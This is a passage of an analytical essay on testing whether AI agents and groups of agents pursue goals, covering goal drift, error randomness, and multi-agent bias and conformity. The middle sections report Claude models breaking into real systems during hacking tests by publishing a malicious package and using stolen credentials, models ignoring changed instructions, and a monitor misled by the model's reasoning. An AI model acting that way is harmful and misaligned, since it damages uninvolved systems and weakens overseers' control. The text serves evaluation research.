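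Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini scored almost zero on goal drift. The researchers then had other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, generally moved further from it after taking over. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently. Testing Qwen3-235B only from a fresh start would have missed this drift.

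In another experiment, the researchers changed the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, like a broken thermostat that keeps heating to 20 degrees after someone turns the dial. Until the change, nobody could have told them apart from models that were following their instructions.

The verdict also depends on which variable is measured. In runs that GPT-4o-mini had begun, some models spent all their new money correctly after the goal changed but didn't sell the old stocks. For example, an agent might inherit $80 of wrong stocks and $20 of right ones, then spend $10 correctly in each of the next five quarters. Its purchases would show no drift, but 53 percent of its portfolio would still be in the wrong stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the agent to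 use its entire budget, including stocks it already held.

According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports more abrupt failures in a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's memory was.

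Some runs probably go wrong gradually and others suddenly, but averaging across runs can make sudden failures look gradual. If each run has a 1 percent chance per step of going wrong suddenly and permanently, 61 percent of runs are still on course after 50 steps and 37 percent after 100. A chart of the average would show a smooth decline, even though no individual run declined gradually.

It also helps to ask whether the goal is missing from the text the model is working from, or is there but the model has lost track of what it refers to. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls the first commitment drift and the second binding drift. An agent told to delete the test database might forget the job, or might remember it and delete the wrong database. The second agent is more dangerous because it is still pursuing a goal. *The Horizon Gap* warns that software that shortens an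 agent's history to save space can silently erase parts of it. Commitment drift can result if the goal is in one of those parts.

### Are the errors systematic or random?

If an agent wants the wrong thing, it should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to separate two kinds of failure. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which is how far its typical result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results scatter:

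error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors come entirely from variance.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety became more random as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The long attempts were still more random, though about equally successful. Larger models' errors were less random on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

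However, how random a failure looks depends on the grain. Imagine an agent that has to write code to pass ten tests, and that always skips one part of the job, chosen at random, to finish sooner. Scored test by test, it passes each test 90 percent of the time, so bias² is 0.01, variance is 0.09, and 90 percent of the error is random. But if the observer counts how many tests it passes, the count is nine every time, and none of the error is random. Hägele and colleagues score programming tasks test by test, so their method could miss a consistent habit like this.

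They also say that their tasks had clear right answers and that they don't think training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing. When it does, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. So their results are good evidence that long runs often go wrong by accident, but much weaker evidence that a model with a badly chosen reward would be harmless.

### Four break-ins

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic, which develops them, reported three such incidents on July 30 after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a fourth in September. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent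 cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines what the models were trying to do.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5 and lasted 1,881 actions. Around action 400, the model was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It needed the phone number to register an email address, and the email address to open an account on PyPI, a public library of software. There it planned to publish a malicious package that the practice target would install, which would give it access to the flag. When it couldn't get money, it found a free email service and carried on with the plan, which is good evidence that money was only a means. A reviewer who read only the part of the record around action 400 might have concluded that money was the goal.

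At the scale of the run, the model was pursuing the flag, as instructed. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempt to hide anything. But fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. People wanted the model to get the flag without touching anyone else's machines, which is a different goal from just getting the flag.

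The model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Even the complete record doesn't show whether it would have stopped had it known the internet was real, because everything it did fits either answer. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model was mistaken and would otherwise have stopped, and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment because it had relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

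The conclusion changed because of experiments in which researchers restarted the model partway through the run with small changes to the text in front of it. They added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the PyPI plan. The share of restarts in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead just as often, about 45 percent of the time. It always gave up the original route only when a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of restarts.

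The researchers also showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so after only 1 percent of its actions. The network could recognize the evidence but hardly ever did while acting as an agent in the middle of its task. A tester who questioned only the fresh copies would have seen a model that seemed careful.

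Something similar happened when the researchers inserted a message near the harmful actions to remind the model to deal only with systems named in its task.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Restarts in which it stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues partly because it has been continuing. This resembles the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found, but here the model was following its own earlier steps.

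The other models differed. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company and assumed that this was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden cut its actions against the site from 69 to 23 percent of restarts, and a firmer message from the operator cut them to zero. All four of its runs in this incident mistook the same company for the target, so a long run can end in the same error again and again. (Anthropic found these runs by searching for trouble, so they can't show how common such errors are.)

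An unreleased research model stopped by itself when it recognized a real company's name. This is weak evidence that it respected a limit, because when researchers restarted it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each later stretch of ten actions offered the same independent chance, it would stop within 100 actions 43 percent of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. When the researchers gave the model a way to end the task without penalty, it used that option every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. A tester who saw only the model's attack on the target would have overestimated the strength of its goal of capturing the flag.

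One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the opposite mistake. It flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as not real.

### The training behind the break-ins

Anthropic did not find a single cause in the model's training, but one decision probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first had practiced on some impossible tasks where the only rewarded behavior was accepting failure. Employees found the second version much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within normal variation, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out that practice a mistake.

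Choosing between versions of an assistant is an outer loop, somewhat like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. People who try out an assistant for a few weeks may well prefer the version that gives up less often, and they would rarely see what it does after a thousand actions on an impossible task. Their choices could therefore select for a model that refuses to give up, even though nobody set out to select one.

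### How long to watch

The length of task that AI models can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to research that Menon and colleagues cite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report on public models from the evaluation group METR, finds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Finishing a long task doesn't require a long horizon, since an agent could do it by taking one sensible step after another.

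As tasks get longer, a 30-step stock-trading test covers a smaller part of what an agent can do. Testers should observe at least one whole task as long as those the agent will get in real use, including what it does after it succeeds or finds that success is impossible. The Claude runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the trouble usually began after the intended route had failed. At one minute per action, a person would need 31 hours to read the Mythos 5 record, so testers will have to sample or use monitors that can be fooled. It makes sense to look most closely at the points where an agent changes its method, loses access to something or has its history shortened.

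### Using the three tests on an AI agent

In the disturbance test, the tester restarts the agent several times from the same point, blocks the route it is using, and offers it what it seems to want by another route. If the agent then drops the first route, that route was only a means. The tester should also change the instructions and see whether the behavior changes with them. This test can miss a goal that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to create. For example, Anthropic had never tried an impossible hacking task with mixed signals about whether it was real. The test can also mislead if the agent realizes it is being tested. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after correctly saying that their surroundings were fake.

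To apply the intentional stance, the tester predicts what the agent will do next from the beliefs and desires attributed to it, then compares the result with a simpler prediction, such as "it will keep doing what it was doing". In the Mythos 5 run, assuming the agent wanted the flag predicts its switch from buying a phone number to finding free email, which the simpler prediction misses. The simpler prediction is more accurate about how quickly a reminder wears off. The tester is most likely to go wrong when copying the beliefs from the agent's own account, as Anthropic did in July.

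The candidate goals that a tester scores should include ones nobody intended. When the choice is simply to stop or continue, "stay within the task's scope" scores 0.37 nats just after the reminder appears and 0.005 nats, practically chance, one turn later. A single score for Mythos 5 would average over these situations and wouldn't accurately describe any of them.

A score can also hide rare behavior. An agent that stays within its limits in 999 tasks out of 1,000 gets 99 percent of the maximum score for "stay within the task's scope", even if it breaks into a company in the remaining task. The tester has to read that run separately.

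## Looking for goals in a group of AI agents

A tester who has checked every agent in a group can still be wrong about the group. Small preferences can add up as agents pass work to one another, and agents that behave well alone may follow each other into doing something none would have chosen. It is often hard to tell whether the group has a goal or its behavior is only the combined effect of the agents' habits.

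### A pipeline with ten small leans

Suppose a health-news site runs on ten AI agents. Two of them pick leads and draft stories, four review the drafts, three rank them, and one decides what to publish. Half the leads have an alarming angle (variant A) and half have a calm one (variant B). Every agent forwards 60 percent of the alarming items it receives and 50 percent of the calm ones.

If an agent receives equal numbers of alarming and other items, about 55 percent of what it passes on is alarming, or odds of 1.2 to 1. As a choice between A and B, that scores 0.004 nats, barely better than chance. An auditor who gives one agent 100 items of each kind would expect it to pass on 60 alarming items and 50 others, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The agent can also give a respectable reason for each decision, such as that the alarming story was more urgent.

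After ten stages, about six of every thousand alarming leads remain, compared with one of every thousand calm ones. The odds that a published story is alarming are now 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, so 86 percent of published stories are alarming. The whole pipeline's score is 0.29 nats per story, about 70 times that of one stage.

The auditor could have found this by pooling the tests instead of clearing the agents one at a time. Across all ten agents, 600 of 1,000 alarming items would pass, compared with 500 of 1,000 calm ones. Luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

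The agents' leans multiply only if they are independent. If every agent rejects calm stories only for being too long, the first two or three agents remove the long ones and the rest find few left to reject. If five agents lean toward alarm and five lean equally toward calm, the leans cancel and the site publishes an even mix.

### Shared bias or correction?

An 86 percent share of alarming stories could come from a shared bias or from the group steering toward alarm. The disturbance test can help tell these apart by removing three of the ten agents from the chain. If each of the remaining seven multiplies the odds of an alarming story by 1.2, the odds are 1.2⁷, or about 3.6 to 1, so the alarming share should fall to 78 percent. If the share stays at 78 percent, the group has a shared bias. If it climbs back to 86 percent, the remaining agents have changed what they do, which is evidence that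 the group is correcting toward an outcome.

The correction would be hard to see in any one agent. Each of the seven would only have to raise its odds from 1.2 to 1.3, which would increase the alarming share of what it passes on from 54.5 to 56.5 percent. The observer also has to wait for enough stories, because chance can easily hide the difference between 78 and 86 percent with 50 stories, though 200 are usually enough.

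The agents must also get information about the shortfall. If the ranking agents get it from the site's click figures, hiding those figures should stop the recovery. If the share recovers only because an engineer notices the falling traffic and adjusts the agents, the system that corrects the shortfall includes the engineer.

Pushing the share up also helps. Adding three agents with the same lean would raise it to 91 percent. A group that is holding the share at 86 percent should then bring it back down, while a group that favors alarm without limit should leave it at 91 percent.

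### Chains that amplify a lean

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) tested real chains of this kind. Four agents in turn considered 70 scenarios, such as a visa application or an organ transplant, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent divided 100 percent among the candidates and gave its reasons, which later agents could read. The researchers measured how uneven each split was using the Gini coefficient, which is zero for an equal split, 0.27 for 60-20-20 and 0.40 for 70-20-10.

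The splits tended to become more uneven along the chain for all eight models. Giving the agents different professions or jobs did not prevent this, although an agent told to reflect critically sometimes reduced the unevenness for one stage. Mixing models did not prevent it either. In a more densely connected design, the final unevenness was 2.04 times the starting level with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times with a mix of the two.

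The prompts told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so these results are weaker evidence of hidden prejudice than they first appear. The mechanism also differs from the one in the news pipeline. Li and colleagues think an early agent often leans one way by accident, and later agents take its stated reasons as support. Similarly, when the researchers added a sentence about young innovators to a visa scenario, the first agent favored the youngest candidate, and the others favored that candidate even more.

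Accidents alone would not favor the same groups every time, but across all 70 scenarios, the final choices of one chain leaned toward younger people, women and Black people. To test whether later agents are following earlier ones or have their own preference, an experimenter could change the first agent's favorite. Agents that only follow should increasingly choose the new favorite, while agents with their own preference should move back toward the old one.

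The problem also occurs in newer models. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which included GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, found that biasing two agents in a pipeline produced more bias than biasing either one alone. Letting a conventional machine-learning model arbitrate helped, but less when more agents were biased. Monitoring may not help much because, as the Gradient Institute points out, when similar agents fail together, their checks all agree.

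### What a group adds to its members

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) examines whether a group's behavior contains anything that its members' separate behavior does not. Riedl had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

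Suppose the target is 300 and all ten agents guess 25. The total is 250, which is too low. If every agent then adds 10, the total is 350, which is too high, and the group may swing back and forth indefinitely. If only five of them add 10, the group hits the target. Success therefore depends on the agents behaving differently, though nobody has told them who should do what.

One of Riedl's measures is

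S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next),

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells an observer about another. The first term is how well the group's present state predicts its next one. The second adds up how well each agent's guess predicts it alone. A positive score means that the whole predicts more than the sum of its parts.

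Two artificial cases show what raises and lowers the score. In the first, two agents each guess high or low at random, except that a pair whose guesses match keeps matching and a pair whose guesses differ keeps differing. If half of all pairs match, knowing whether a pair matches now gives one bit of information about the next round, while knowing one agent's guess gives none, so the score is 1. In the second, ten identical agents all repeat the same guess every round, and that guess is equally likely to be high or low. The group's state gives one bit about the next round, but so does each agent's guess, so the score is 1 − 10, or −9.

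Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In one, the agents had only the rules. In another, they also had a persona, and in the third, they had a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. To rule out coincidence, he compared the scores with those from shuffled records, in which he mixed up the agents' identities or put their guesses out of step.

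The corrected scores were above zero in all three conditions, but only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance from a well-calibrated test. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so an observer judging a single group could not have relied on this measure.

The agents with the extra instruction had the most distinct roles, and theirs were the only groups in which sets of three agents helped predict the group's next error. Yet these groups were not significantly more successful overall. Neither complementary behavior nor alignment predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Agents can also develop roles without such an instruction. Anthropic reports that agents searching for software flaws learned to specialize, but that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on each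 other's work.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that AI researchers should generally use measures of this kind. The measures separate information that only one member has, information that several members each have, and information available only from members taken together. Under this proposal, a group's behavior is emergent only if it involves the third kind of information.

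Riedl's measure is a reasonable test for emergence but a poor one for goals. His groups had a goal from the start because the experimenter gave them one. The news pipeline would score zero if what happened to one story had no effect on the next, even though 86 percent of its output leans one way. A group of identical agents that all steered toward the same outcome could even score below zero.

### Following the majority

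Conformity can keep a group in a state that its members would not have chosen. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions. At every step, they told one randomly chosen agent what all the others thought and asked for its own choice. The agents remembered nothing from earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, a single formula described most of the choices well:

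P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

P is the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion. The number m runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. h is the agent's own preference, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority.

For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the group holds the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 6 percent of the time. A group that starts evenly divided will therefore tend toward the first opinion, while one that starts with a large majority for the second can keep that majority for a long time.

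De Marzo and colleagues then ran what amounts to a disturbance test on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They added agents that never changed their opinions and later removed them. For a pair of opinions about gender, adding 35 of these agents changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after they were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the group returned to supporting renewable energy even after 225 had been added and removed.

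Each agent's own preference is enough to explain the return, even though it looks like a correction by the group. The tipped group is closer to having an emergent goal. Because the agents have no memory, each choice is in effect made by a new member, yet the majority persists, even though the same agents would usually choose the other opinion if the group were evenly divided. Still, each agent's tendency to agree with the majority explains why the group can settle on either opinion, which a goal of promoting one of them does not.

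Group size also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can amplify an individual bias, create a new one or override a model's preference. These effects do not change steadily as groups grow, so a tester can't assume that a group of 50 will behave like a larger version of a group of five. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found sharp agreement when each agent had a strong enough bias and a low temperature setting, which makes a model's choices less random.

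How often an observer checks an agent's opinion can change the pattern they see. In around 10,000 simulated communities, *Physics of Agents* (2026) found that some agents never changed their opinion, some switched once, some switched and later returned, and others went back and forth repeatedly. If an agent switches between two opinions every round, an observer who checks only every second round will see the same opinion each time.

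Copying would be better evidence of a goal if agents mainly copied what worked. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language-model agents with programs that use statistical methods to decide where to search. The language models copied the most, but the correlation between how much they copied and how well they did was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the statistical programs.

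Copying can explain cooperation that looks deliberate. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and began using it to help each other pass a timed test, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent lasted about an hour and then remembered nothing. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reproduced most of the population's collective structure with three simple models of copying, each with a single adjustable number. The models accounted for how many agents gathered on each page, which pieces they used in their names, and why each page was consistent internally but different from the others. An observer can explain those patterns without assuming that the population as a whole had a goal, though individual agents may still have had the goal of passing the test.

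### Processes that outlast their members

A process may keep its direction even when different agents carry out its steps. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

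Critch is mainly worried about economic competition. Companies automate their managers first in one of his stories and their engineers first in another. In both, slower companies fall behind, automated companies trade more and more with each other, and people eventually lose control of resources they need to survive. He describes competitive pressure as a control loop that favors faster production, no matter who the producer is. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles and market structure account for such outcomes better than particular firms' choices do.

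The stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since Critch decided how each would end. One could object that a company's AI would stop expanding production if it really served shareholders who were running out of food and water. Competition might prevent that if owners who stopped to check on their AI lost business to owners who didn't, but somebody would have to show that this pressure is strong enough. The objection does not apply to the news pipeline, where an operator could replace all ten agents and still get alarming stories if the site kept choosing agents by their clicks.

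Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. He regards the two ways of describing them as complementary. One suggests improving the agents, which for the news site could mean retraining a reviewer. The other suggests changing the pressures on them, which could mean no longer rewarding clicks.

A real incident shows how hard it is to judge whether a process depends on particular members. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but ran collective projects. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Activity fell after the main coordinators' runs ended, but many other runs had ended too, and the work had produced few useful results, so the drop doesn't show that the coordinators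 were indispensable.

*The Hermon Moment* (2026), a philosophical paper on the incident, argues that the original task of one of these agents is not enough to fully explain what it did. An observer also needs to know what other agents had promised, assigned and come to treat as normal. That is a good reason to keep records of the whole group, whether or not the group is itself an agent. The paper does not claim that the group met every condition for being one.

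### Emergent goals among other risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two reviewers keep undoing each other's edits. Conflict occurs when agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when reviewers who should check each other's work agree to approve everything.

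They also list seven factors that can lead to such failures. In the news pipeline, these might look as follows.

| Risk factor | Possible example |
| --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | A reviewer knows that a source is unreliable, but the ranking agents don't |
| Network effects | One reviewer supplies every ranking agent, so its errors reach all of them |
| Selection pressures | The site keeps the agents whose stories get the most clicks |
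| Destabilizing dynamics | Two ranking agents react to each other's scores and swing back and forth |
| Commitment and trust | Reviewers can't rely on a drafter's promise to check facts, so each checks them again |
| Emergent agency | Together, the agents steer readers toward a view that none of them promotes |
| Multi-agent security | An outsider manipulates one agent, and the others trust its output |

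Emergent agency includes new abilities and new goals. Hammond and colleagues compare it to a termite colony. We can predict a lot by saying that the colony is trying to build a mound, though it makes little sense to say this of one termite. Their AI example is a group of moderation bots that gradually shift the political views of a social network's users, though each bot only tries to increase engagement or remove unwanted posts.

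They distinguish emergence from accumulation, so the ten small leans in the news pipeline would not count as emergence. In early 2025, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents and called the discussion speculative. Experiments since then have shown that groups can coordinate and hold unexpected positions, but this is not yet clear evidence that a group has a goal of its own.

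### Does "the pipeline wants" add anything?

A skeptic could say that "the pipeline wants alarming stories" adds nothing to a description of what each agent does and what the pipeline's operators reward. The skeptic is right about the pipeline with ten fixed leans. The list of leans predicts 86 percent, and it also predicts 78 percent after three agents leave. Someone who believed that the pipeline was aiming for 86 percent would wrongly expect the figure to return to 86 percent after they left.

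The two views predict different results, so an experiment can help decide between them. Suppose the site publishes 200 stories once the remaining agents have had time to adjust. If 172 are alarming, the evidence favors recovery to 86 percent over a steady 78 percent by about 50 to 1. If 156 are alarming, it favors the steady 78 percent by about 120 to 1.

A full recovery would not settle the argument, because the skeptic could expand the list to include the click figures and the agents' responses to them. The longer list might then predict everything the goal predicts. The goal would still be useful if it predicted as well with less information, especially if the site replaced two agents every week, so that the list kept going out of date. The case for the goal would be even stronger if it also predicted which leads the agents look for when their usual source runs out.

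Describing the whole system can also reveal an incentive that is easy to miss in its parts. In the actor-critic program, neither the actor nor the critic seems to have an incentive to manipulate its surroundings, yet the program as a whole does. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a one-step version, the coarser single-agent model faithfully summarizes the detailed one. Here "the program wants reward" compactly describes how the incentives combine.

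A fair test of whether a group of language models has a goal would compare at least three hypotheses: the models each have their own leanings, they copy one another, or the group acts as a single agent with a goal. The experimenter should record what each hypothesis predicts before changing the models' incentives or replacing some of the models. If copying predicts the results as well as a group goal does, there is little reason to add the goal. Simulations make it practical to repeat such changes many times, and Rajcic and Søgaard recommend using them to study how goal-directed behavior emerges.

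### A procedure for groups

Someone who suspects that a group of agents has a goal could proceed as follows.

1. **Name the outcome first.** Choose the variable, such as the share of alarming stories, and the candidate goals before looking at the results. Include some dull explanations, such as a shared lean or copying.
2. **Log at several levels.** Record each agent's choices and what it could see at the time, what enters and leaves each stage, and what the group finally produces. Keep a dated record of instructions, rewards and changes that people make. Pool the results across agents as well as checking each one.
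3. **Sample at several intervals.** Look at the news pipeline story by story, day by day and month by month. Daily totals may hide agents that reverse each other's decisions within the hour, while a week of stories may be too short to show a correction that depends on monthly traffic reports.
4. **Swap members.** Replace some agents with copies, then with models from another developer, and then with neutral filters. Replacing one leaning agent with a neutral one would lower the alarming share only from 86 to 84 percent, so it helps to replace several at once. If the outcome survives every swap, look for a cause in the rewards, the shared instructions or the way the agents are connected.
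5. **Disturb the outcome.** Push the share up and down, for instance by having an editor choose the stories for a week, then stop and see where it goes. Repeat this with the click figures hidden. If people adjust the agents during the test, either stop them or count them as part of the system.
6. **Compare predictions on new data.** Score the candidate goals, and check whether any of them predicts the group's response better than the simpler explanations do.
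7. **Report the verdict with its frame.** State the boundary, the variables, the sampling interval, the observation window, the horizon and the goals considered. For the news site, a report might read: "We watched the ten agents for eight weeks, with their operators excluded, and recorded every published story. The alarming share fell from 86 to 78 percent when we removed three agents, and did not recover in the following month. We found a shared lean toward alarming stories but no sign that the group corrects for its loss. We did not test whether the operators would have restored it."
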